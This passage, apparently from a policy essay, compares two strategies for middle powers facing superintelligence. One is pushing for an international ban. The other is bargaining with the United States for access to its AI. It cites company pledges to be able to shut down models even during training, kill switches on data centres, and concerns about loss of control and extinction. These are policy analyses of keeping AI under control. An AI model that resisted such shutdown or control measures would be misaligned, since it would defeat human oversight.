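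Lawmakers have gone further than their governments. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). When the Foreign Office was asked about talks with other countries on superintelligence, it described shared research and testing but did not mention a ban (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Canada, MPs and senators from several parties have backed a ControlAI statement calling for an international ban on a "trust but verify" basis.

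The latest joint statement came from Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training. The governments promised common evaluations and faster reporting of incidents. None of them promised to stop anything or to penalise anyone who didn't join.

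These statements could still help a later coalition, since officials are getting used to working together and to writing about loss of control in official documents. But the governments are asking AI companies for cooperation, while the middle-power agreement would have them sanction those companies' home countries. Alfour himself has written that it once seemed conceivable that a single G20 country could lead the way to a ban, but that it no longer does.

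### Bargaining for access instead

Other advisers want middle powers to use the same leverage for a different purpose. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States may then dominate the world economy. Davidson advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States stay ahead of China and to insist on access to the best American AI in return.

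Other countries could host data centres for American companies, buy shares in those companies, and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be costly. They would also need an alternative to the United States, and Davidson thinks China is the only credible one. If the United States refused them access to AI and China offered it, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead.

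Later, allies could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. If the United States still seemed on course to dominate everyone, they should demand a pause, although Davidson thinks Washington might refuse and considers a pause a stopgap anyway. Finally, they would ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries. Davidson admits that this would be very hard to verify and could look insane to Americans, who would have to give up control of the superintelligence permanently.

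Leicht agrees that middle powers should stop trying to control how others develop AI. He wants them to build defences against misuse and protect their economies instead. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, similarly recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country develops and uses AI in line with its own interests.

Asking for access is much more likely to succeed than asking for a halt. American companies want more customers and more places to build, so Washington would give up little by agreeing. A threat to withhold chips is also easier to believe when the demand is modest. And if the danger from ASI is small, access is worth more to a middle power than a halt would be.

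But access to American AI doesn't reduce the risk of extinction, and getting it could increase that risk. Every data centre that a middle power hosts for an American company adds to the computing power in the race. Carrying out the threat to supply China would speed up Chinese AI development. A country that had come to rely on American AI would also find it harder to join an embargo later, so a government can't simply try Davidson's plan first and keep the embargo in reserve.

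The two approaches share some early steps. Under either, a middle power should keep control of its chip industry, hire people who understand frontier AI, and agree with its neighbours on what they would do if the United States threatened one of them. It could also make inspections a condition of hosting a data centre. American companies might accept this condition to build sooner. If the superpowers ever agreed to a halt, inspectors would already be in some data centres.
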